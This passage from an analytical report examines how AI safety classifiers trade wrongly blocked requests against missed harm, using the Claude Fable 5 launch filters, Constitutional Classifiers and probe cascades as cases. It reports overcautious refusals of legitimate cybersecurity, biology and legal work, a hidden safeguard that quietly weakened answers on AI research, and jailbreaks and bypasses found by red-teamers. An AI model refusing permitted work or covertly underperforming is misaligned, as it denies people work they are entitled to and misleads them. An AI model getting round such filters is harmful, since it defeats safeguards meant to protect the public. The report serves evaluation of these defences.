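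None of these level names specifies a false-block rate or a miss rate. To measure those rates, a deployer has to run labelled requests through the filter at each level and count the errors. Google Cloud has a restricted-access setting that blocks nothing but returns the scores, so customers can apply their own threshold. If the filter is off, it returns no scores, so the customer has no record of what it would have blocked.

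A deployer can also measure the wrong filter. In Microsoft Foundry, a customer can attach one guardrail to a model and another to an agent, a program that uses the model to carry out tasks with other software. The agent's guardrail replaces the model's. If the model's violence filter is set to high and the agent's to low, the agent runs at low. If the agent's guardrail has no violence control for the commands it sends to other software, nothing checks those commands for violence, whatever the model's settings are.

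## What wrongly blocked requests cost and how that limits protection

In the previous section, every threshold that caught most of the harm also blocked a great many harmless requests. Those blocks waste users' time and drive away the deployer's customers, and a deployer who finds these losses too high raises the threshold. The false-block rate a deployer will tolerate therefore limits how much harm the filter can stop.

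### The most a filter can stop

With a false-block budget of α, the deployer does best by lowering the threshold until the false-block rate reaches α. The recall at that point, R(α), is the height of the ROC curve above α, and it gives the limit:

harmful requests stopped ≤ harmful requests received × R(α).

The severity of the harm does not appear in this formula. If each miss did ten times as much damage, the filter would still stop the same share of harmful requests, and the total damage from misses would be ten times as large. The filter would stop a larger share only if the deployer tolerated a larger α because of the severity.

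For the example classifier, R(α) is 46% at a false-block rate of 0.1%. The same curve also gives the false-block rate that a team would have to accept to reach a given recall:

| Share of harmful requests stopped | False-block rate needed | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13% | about 13,000 |
| 75% | 1.0% | about 100,000 |
| 90% | 4.3% | about 430,000 |
| 95% | 8.8% | about 880,000 |
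| 99% | 25% | about 2.5 million |

Suppose a risk analysis is based on the filter stopping 95% of harmful requests, but the product team accepts a false-block rate of only 0.1%. No threshold meets both conditions, so the team would need a second safeguard or a classifier whose scores for harmful requests centre on about 4.7 instead of 3.

Even a low rate of false blocks per request can affect many people. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of requests at random, someone who sent 20 requests a day for a month would have a 45% chance of being blocked at least once. An AI agent that called the model 200 times to finish a task would have an 18% chance.

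### Three versions of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's January 2025 work on Constitutional Classifiers is the clearest published case of this limit. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and prioritized robustness in its design and thresholds. It refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate they called impractically high. In the example, a filter that blocked 44% of harmless requests would stop 99.8% of harmful ones.

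They then expanded the description of harmless content, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. They used these methods for an improved version with the same subject rules as the prototype, and for a third version that covered only chemical weapons.

Human red-teamers attacked only the prototype:

| Version | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | How the team tested its resistance |
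|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four kinds of weapon | about 44% | An estimated 183 active participants attacked it for more than 3,000 hours |
| Improved version, same subject rules | about 1.74% | The team replayed a sample of the prompts people had written against the prototype |
| Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Automated attacks |

The participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. No report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak (a method that works on most forbidden questions) from a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers, but does not specify which version the jailbreak defeated.

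The improved version let through a smaller share of the replayed prompts than the prototype did, which suggests the team had built a better classifier as well as raising the threshold. But the replay was a weak test, because many participants had reworded their questions so heavily that even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts. People attacking the improved version directly might also have found weaknesses that the prototype didn't have. Human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, so a team should not cite that testing as evidence for a filter that refuses 1.74%.

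The 0.38-point increase amounts to only about 19 conversations, so, allowing for chance, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Anthropic still considered the increase frustrating for users.

On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, an increase about nine times as large as on general traffic. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers weren't capable enough in chemistry to classify the harder questions correctly. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness.

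### Lost work

When a filter wrongly blocks a request, the most direct harm is that the user cannot do the work or has to do it some other way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them or gave only vague help.

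The refusals affected some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. Removing those statements from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%.

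The models themselves refused these requests, not a separate classifier, and newer models may behave differently. But a classifier can easily make the same kind of mistake, as the Gemini probes did with hard negatives.

Biologists face a similar problem with filters. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on biology tasks and found significant refusal rates even for routine ones. The model providers' filters blocked so many requests that the agent itself decided whether to refuse in only a fraction of the runs. In law, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models running on an organisation's own computers refused more when told they were being used for criminal-law work. Claims of legal authority made refusals more likely, as claims of authorisation had in the cybersecurity study.

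A person can reword a blocked request, ask a colleague or do the task by hand. Campbell and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent may be unable to do any of these, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished. They did not test agents, but the concern is reasonable because an agent may make hundreds of calls with nobody watching.

### Users who leave or reword

It is hard to measure how many users leave because of a refusal. People who send risky requests tend to have shorter conversations anyway, so a simple comparison overstates how many departures refusals cause. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using the randomness in how language models write. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so he could compare what the two users did next.

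The study covered 15 models in two public collections of conversations. It had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and collection. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. For one model, Koala-13b, the adjustment shrank the raw gap from 21 points to 3.

Most people who stayed were still trying to get the refused answer. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% tried to get round the refusal. After an ordinary answer, only 6.5% of follow-ups looked like jailbreak attempts. Complaints were about eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer.

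Kireyev studied both justified and mistaken refusals by models from 2023 to 2025, and the users were largely enthusiasts and testers. If the same range applied to the example service, 10,000 false blocks a day would end 300 to 1,700 additional conversations, which is a small loss among 10 million requests. The loss could still be serious for a business if those users closed their accounts, which the study did not measure. Kireyev cites earlier research on a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failed exchange, although the failure may not have caused all of them.

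In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. An explanation made a refusal more acceptable when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Refusals also did not lead participants to consider the system's other answers more accurate. These refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, so people might judge a safety refusal differently.

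Users' reactions also depend on how the system refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants rated responses to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without usable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A filter that only stops the answer gives a flat refusal. Better wording can make each false block bother users less, and so might let a deployer tolerate more of them, but the user still doesn't get the answer.

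### Appeals and review

If users can appeal, somebody has to read the appeals. None of these user studies counted appeals, so a team has to estimate the labour from its own traffic. Suppose 5% of wrongly blocked users in the example appeal and each appeal takes five minutes to review. A false-block rate of 0.1% would then lead to 500 appeals and about 42 hours of work each day, rising to 5,000 appeals and more than 400 hours at a rate of 1%.

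Reviewing every block would be far more expensive. At the 0.1% setting, reviewers would look at about 22 harmless requests for each harmful one. They would need to know enough chemistry or security to tell the two apart, and people with those skills are expensive. An appeal that takes a day would also do little to help someone whose network is under attack.

### Languages and dialects

Filters can also wrongly block some people more often because of how they write. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters for image generators on the same prompts in standard American English and five other kinds of English. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one open filter, NSFW-T, wrongly blocked 15.58% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. The rate for Indian English was nearly the same as for standard English, and the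 rate for Jamaican English was about half the standard English rate.

A language model translated the prompts into the dialects, so the wording may not match how people really write. The researchers checked for this by translating the prompts back and found that the meaning had hardly changed. They also added random typing errors to the standard prompts to test whether the filter reacted to any unusual text, and concluded that it was responding to features of the dialects.

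Filters can also give speakers of some dialects less protection. The detection rate of OpenAI's moderation service for harmful prompts was 3.11 percentage points lower in African American English than in standard English, and 4.60 points lower in Jamaican English.

Studies disagree on whether models wrongly refuse more requests in English or in other languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models refused harmless prompts more often in Indian languages than in English in all 20 comparisons, with English rates of only 1.5% to 2.8%. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for GPT-5.2, which refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. A deployer therefore can't assume that English speakers get the fewest wrong refusals, and has to measure each language separately.

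A low false-block rate in one language can also mean that the filter barely works in that language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in 11 languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless ones that resembled hate speech. In Hindi written in Latin script, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 19.9% of the harmless statements, its lowest rate for any language, and missed 77.1% of the hateful ones, its highest. In English, it wrongly flagged 26.2% of the harmless statements and missed 8.6% of the hateful ones.

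Judged by false blocks alone, the system seems to treat Hindi speakers best. All the false-block rates are high because the harmless items were hard negatives and Qwen3Guard was built to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, but the example still shows why a team should report both false blocks and missed harm for each language. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a filter less sensitive to help speakers of a dialect also reduces their protection.

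### What an average hides

A low average can conceal a very high rate for a small group, because the average weights each group by its share of the traffic. Suppose that chemists send 1% of a service's harmless requests and the filter blocks 5% of theirs, while it blocks 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall false-block rate is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%.

The service keeps false blocks within its 0.1% limit, yet chemists are 100 times as likely as other users to be wrongly blocked and account for half of all false blocks. The same limit would allow the filter to block every request from a profession that sends 1 in 1,000 requests.

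Refusal rates in real systems also vary widely by subject. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found refusal rates from 8.0% to 99.4%, depending on the benchmark. To find out whose harmless requests the filter blocks most often, a deployer has to break down harmless traffic by subject, profession and language. The deployer also has to limit the rate of wrongly blocked requests for groups as well as overall.

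Small samples make it harder to tell whether a filter's error rate differs between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, and a team tested 100 items in each, the best and worst languages would still appear to differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Testing about 200 items per language gives an 80% chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse than the others. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 items per language.

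### Why misses are harder to see than false blocks

A block leaves a record, and the person it affects has a reason to complain. When the filter misses a request it should have blocked, the user gets what they wanted and won't report it. Any resulting harm may happen months later, where the deployer never hears about it, or not at all.

The deployer can look for misses by sampling allowed requests, but harmful ones are rare. At the 0.1% setting in the example, about 536 of nearly 10 million allowed requests a day are harmful, or 1 in 18,600. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one harmful request. By contrast, about 96 of every 100 blocked requests would be harmless, so a reviewer could find many false blocks in an afternoon.

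Even false blocks are partly hidden, because many users reword their request or leave without saying anything. In responses sampled from two collections of conversations, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback, so feedback is a poor way to count them. Complaints also don't show which blocks were mistakes. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, users rated responses almost the same whether their motives were harmless or malicious.

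This imbalance tends to push thresholds up. Raising the threshold reduces complaints within days, while the additional misses may never be discovered. Meta, for example, announced in January 2025 that its automated systems would need much higher confidence before removing content, because they had made too many mistakes. A deployer can have good reasons for such a change, but it should test the filter on known harmful examples before and after, since ordinary monitoring is unlikely to show how much protection has been lost.

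### Accepting more false blocks for catastrophic harm

One objection is that this limit is commercial, not technical. If a missed request could help someone kill thousands of people, a company could decide to block 9% of harmless requests, or 44%, instead of 0.1%, and accept the loss of business.

The objection is right that the budget is a choice. *RefusalBench* (2026) describes leading AI companies now competing openly on low false refusal rates, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that refusal rates varied so much between providers that they evidently don't agree on how much research value to give up for safety. But while a company can choose any budget, the classifier determines how much recall that budget allows. With the example classifier, a company has to block 8.8% of harmless requests to stop 95% of harmful ones.

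The usual argument against strict filters is that people switch off or avoid a filter they find unusable. A business that rents the model may turn the filter down or choose another supplier, and users may move to a model without a filter. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers already use unfiltered models, so strict refusals mostly hold back defenders.

How much this matters depends on how many harmful requests move to a service with no filter. Suppose the example service lowers its threshold so that it stops 95% of the harmful requests it receives, up from 46%. If more than about half of the harmful requests then move to an unfiltered service, the stricter setting stops fewer in total than the lenient one did. Even so, if the unfiltered models are much less capable, driving an attacker to one still gives some protection.

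The studies of user behaviour can't settle this. Kireyev measured whether people continued a conversation, not whether they moved to another model, and found no clear effect in about half the cases. The reply is convincing against a filter that refuses 44% of all requests, because few people would keep using the service. It is much less convincing against a false-block rate of 1% or 2% on a service whose model is clearly better than the alternatives.

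A company could also accept more false blocks on only the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's chemical-weapons version added just 0.38 points on general traffic because most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry. Most users would hardly notice if such a filter were several times stricter, but chemists would, and they already had far more of their questions blocked than other people.

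## Claude Fable 5: a filter set broad, then narrowed

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public, with filters that blocked most questions about biology, including harmless ones. Anthropic preferred wrongly blocking biologists to delaying the release for everyone. Over the next three months, it replaced or revised the main filters.

### What the launch filters blocked

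Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some filters lifted, which was available only to vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to the model had the request blocked and were told why, unless they had set up this fallback.

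In its launch post, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The post counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, so reports of 0.05% of queries do not match it. If flags fell at random, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests were flagged if each session had 20 requests, and about 0.05% if each had 100. Real flags cluster by subject, so neither conversion is reliable.

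The average also hides what happened to biologists. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company wrote that it had intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked. An unsigned user test from launch week, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of what that meant. The tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark to both models. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's filters blocked 43:

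| Subject | Questions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 |
| College chemistry | 15 | 9 |
| College medicine | 15 | 8 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain why the filter blocked more school biology questions than virology questions. But the true block rate for school biology was very probably above 75%, which suggests that the filter reacted more to a question's subject than to its danger. The test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where each block appeared as an error. The tester warned that one error could halt a larger automated job.

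### The safety margin

Anthropic describes the deliberate blocking of probably harmless requests as a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch. In a later post, Anthropic set out four categories of cybersecurity request and how the filter should treat each:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
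|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
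| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, fixing known flaws | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Adding a margin to the invented classifier from the earlier sections, by lowering its threshold from 3.09 to 2.33, stops 286 more harmful requests a day and blocks another 90,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 300 of the requests between the two thresholds is harmful, but together they include more than a quarter of all harmful requests.

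Anthropic illustrates its own margin with a boundary on a line from harmless to harmful requests. It could have moved that boundary by lowering a threshold or by training the classifier to treat more subjects as harmful, but it does not specify in the posts which it did.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are narrow and get only as far as the margin, where the requests they unlock are unlikely to do harm. A breach of the margin is a miss if the tester counts every request the filter was set to block, but not if the tester counts only dangerous requests. A risk analysis that cites a miss rate for such a filter therefore has to state which requests the rate covers.

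Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a long safety document published with the model, reports several tests of the launch safeguards for cybersecurity:

| Test | System tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of ExploitBench, a benchmark of attack skills, with no attempt to evade the filter | Fable 5 | The filter flagged 407 of 410 |
| Harmful single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5's launch safeguards | The model complied with none |
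| An automated attacker with up to 400 turns per task | Fable 5 | It completed 5% of tasks, against 57% with Opus 4.8's usual safeguards |
| A public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one |
| Expert testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A jailbreak for single requests within hours; some multi-step attacks after about two more days |

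The ExploitBench result comes closest to a plain miss rate. The filter missed 3 of 410 runs, or 0.7%, and allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. However, the filter took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, and nobody was trying to hide anything. The UK institute's testers did try to hide what they were doing, and they got answers to single requests within hours, although another partner had found that none of 30 public jailbreaks got an answer. The institute cautioned that its testing time did not measure how strong the safeguards were compared with other models'.

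### The hidden limit on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a fourth safeguard, aimed at work on building the most advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that this safeguard made the model answer such requests less effectively, without notifying the user, instead of blocking them or sending them to Opus. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

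Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, argued that "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else's. Goldman reported that Anthropic apologised the day after launch and promised to make the safeguard visible.

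*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes in full Anthropic's explanation, which was about error rates. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what it blocks, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, and this allowed the company to launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now called this the wrong tradeoff. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other categories, and the company rewrote the relevant parts of the system card on 11 June.

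The claim about false positives is plausible, since attackers find it harder to work around a filter when they can't tell whether it has acted. But secrecy also prevents complaints, because someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task. That makes false blocks nearly as hard for the deployer to discover as misses. The user also doesn't know to switch to another tool.

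### Launching broad or waiting

Anthropic defends the broad biology filter by comparing it with a later release. In its August post, Anthropic estimated that refining the safeguards first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. With the broad filter, people in other fields got the new model immediately, and biologists could still use Opus 4.8. A fallback answer also inconveniences the user less than a refusal does.

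Missing a harmful request could be catastrophic. Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. But dangerous biology often looks like ordinary research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A filter strict enough to catch nearly all attacks would also block much of this work.

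Some critics thought the safeguards blocked too much. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that would not help with cancer research and turned "a bit dumb" on the AI side of Alzheimer's research. He argued that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows science and is bad for humanity overall.

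Anthropic has the stronger argument about launch day, at least for the visible filters. A biologist who got Opus 4.8 on 9 June was no worse off than on 8 June, apart from the annoyance, and chemists and programmers would have gained nothing from a delay. But the comparison with a later release justifies a broad filter only for as long as a narrower one would have taken to build. It doesn't justify permanently blocking school biology or hiding a safeguard from the people it affects.

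A filter also cannot stop all of the threat that Anthropic cites. In August, Anthropic pointed to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic had already conceded in the system card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unfiltered biology capabilities, for example by stealing the model, though it did not believe that such states were prioritising this. A risk analysis should therefore count the filter as protection against people who use the service, but not against theft.

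### A new classifier for one technique

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier.

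The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company lists debugging among the benign uses that the filter should allow.

The 99% is the recall for one technique, not for harmful cybersecurity requests in general. Retraining probably did more against that technique than lowering the old classifier's threshold would have, because the new training targeted the technique directly. The announcement has no figures for additional false blocks or for other kinds of attack, so it is impossible to tell from it whether the classifier improved overall. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but that verdict doesn't include an error rate.

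Anthropic says the bypass did little harm and allowed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Under the cost rule, misses this harmless would not justify interrupting many more programmers. Anthropic may still have had good reason to make the change, since Fable 5 was offline until the government lifted its controls.

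### Fewer biology fallbacks

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to spell out which harmless uses are exempt. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or coursework, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said it would address this through verified access.

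Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the update to 6 August on the company's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. For a time, customers using the same model on different services could therefore have filters with different error rates.

At least part of the 85% must come from the new rules, which treat as harmless whole groups of questions that the launch filter blocked on purpose. Anthropic also says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones. That is believable, because the launch filter blocked even questions about giraffes and so had plenty of room for improvement. But the company's diagram also shows the blocking boundary moving towards the harmful end, which normally lets more harm through.

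The fall in fallbacks doesn't reveal how much each change contributed. Suppose that the launch filter blocked 99% of harmless biology requests, so that an 85% cut leaves about 15%. Applying the invented score curves to biology requests alone gives very different miss rates for the new filter:

| Where harmful scores centre after the update | Harmless biology requests blocked | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
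| 2 (harmful requests are hard to recognise) | 15% | 17% |
| 3 (the original example) | 15% | 2.5% |
| 4 (retraining separates them better) | 15% | 0.15% |

The miss rate would have been close to zero at the launch setting in all three cases, so the important measure is how much it rose.

The August post gives no miss rate for either classifier. Anthropic says only that it verified the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. An outside risk analyst can conclude that far fewer harmless requests fall back and that the company still intends to block the most dangerous subjects, but not that the filter stops as much harm as it did in June.

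At launch, an analyst could reasonably have assumed, without a measured rate, that few undisguised requests for help with a biological weapon got through. To say the same of the August classifier, the analyst would have to test it on harmful requests. The test should include requests that resemble the health and coursework questions the filter now allows, because the new rules give attackers a reason to imitate them.

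Anthropic's use of "false positive" can also mislead an analyst. In the system card for the next model, the term means blocking a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate virology question therefore counts as correct, although it would be a false block under the definition in the earlier sections. This explains how Anthropic could list biology in September among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates while advising professional biologists not to use the model.

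Because those rates are low, Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before the model writes anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. The filter also checks files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything about biology.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

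Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and revised ones for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the revised safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. All users can now use the model to look for flaws in source code. The filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's task.

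Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks, though it is unclear from the card's executive summary whether the margin is wider than Fable 5's or Opus 5's. Either a better classifier more than offset any false blocks that the wider margin added, or the more permissive rules make the comparison with launch look better.

Kelly, writing on the blog of the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as telling Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Some of the drop probably came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for flaws in source code, which it had previously blocked partly on purpose. Allowing a task reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at distinguishing harmful requests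 from harmless ones.

The next version, Fable 5.2, still falls back to less capable models for many cybersecurity and biology queries when its safeguards flag them, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

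## Ways to catch more harm without blocking more harmless requests

Moving a filter's threshold only trades one error for the other. A deployer that has reached its limit on false blocks needs a filter with a higher ROC curve, which misses less harm at the same false-block rate. Engineers can raise the curve by adding a second classifier, letting the classifier read more of the conversation, or improving its rules and training. Deployers can also make each false block less damaging, or treat users they have checked differently.

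### Two classifiers in sequence

In a cascade, a cheap first classifier screens all the traffic and a more accurate second one examines only what the first flags. If the system blocks a request only when both flag it, the rates multiply:

false-block rate = a₁ × a₂

recall = R₁ × R₂

Here a₁ is the share of harmless requests that the first stage escalates, and a₂ is the share of those escalated requests that the second stage blocks. R₁ and R₂ are the corresponding shares for harmful requests.

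Suppose the first stage is the example classifier, with a threshold low enough to escalate 5% of harmless requests and 91% of harmful ones. If the second stage blocks 2% of the harmless requests it receives, the overall false-block rate is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. If the second stage is also an equally good classifier whose errors are unrelated to the first's, it would catch 83% of the harmful requests it receives. The two stages together would then stop 76% of all harmful requests, compared with 46% for a single classifier at the same false-block rate.

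The result is much worse if the second stage is a copy of the first, because both stages misclassify the same requests. A copy that blocks 2% of the escalated harmless requests catches only 51% of the escalated harmful ones. The cascade then stops 46% of the harm, the same as one classifier would. Real pairs fall in between, so a team can't estimate the cascade's error rates by multiplying the rates that the two classifiers have on general traffic. It has to measure the second stage on the requests that the first one escalates.

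The first stage also limits the whole system's recall. In the example, it lets 9% of harmful requests through without escalating them, so even a perfect second stage couldn't catch them. The first threshold should therefore be low, since escalating a harmless request only adds some computation and perhaps a short delay.

### From two classifiers to a probe

Cunningham and colleagues built and attacked four systems at Anthropic. The first had separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second replaced them with the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its request. The third added a first stage, an exchange classifier about a third of the size. The fourth used an activation probe as the first stage instead.

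| System | Computation relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

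An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together, roughly halved both the refusals and the vulnerabilities found per attempt. Moving a threshold would have improved one and worsened the other, so the new classifier seems better at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Some of the improvement may come from model size, because the old answer classifier was a smaller model.

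The cascades mainly saved computation. The third system did about as well as the exchange classifier alone with less than a fifth of the computation, although updating the larger classifier and its software accounted for a threefold reduction. The small first-stage classifier ran on all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, the small one takes about 0.33 units and running the larger one on the traffic it receives takes 0.1, so the first stage used about 77% of the system's computation.

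Screening with a probe takes almost no compute. In the last system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which cuts compute from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so more than 99 in 100 escalated exchanges went through. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by running the system in the background on live traffic during December 2025.

There is only weak evidence that the last system is the most robust. If it were no more robust than the first, there would still be about a 15% chance that it had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two. The four systems also didn't all guard the same model, and the team changed the questions and rewards before testing the third system.

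Participants in the bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for either cascade. But expert testers outside the bounty found some for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The vulnerability rates therefore measure how well bounty participants did, which may be very different from what a determined expert could do.

All four refusal rates are also far below the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues reported for Anthropic's earlier classifiers, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

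### Sending only the doubtful cases to a larger model

Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini has two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests at or below the lower threshold go through, and those at or above the upper one count as harmful straight away. A larger language model decides the cases in between. The false-block rate has two parts:

false-block rate = h + d × b

where h is the share of harmless requests at or above the upper threshold, d is the share that the probe defers to the larger model, and b is the share of those deferred requests that the larger model blocks. The larger model cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes, because it never sees those requests.

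Kramár and colleagues found that deferring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. The probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. Combining them may help because they fail on different material:

| Test material | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests, blocked | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives, blocked | 6.71% | 14.09% |
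| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

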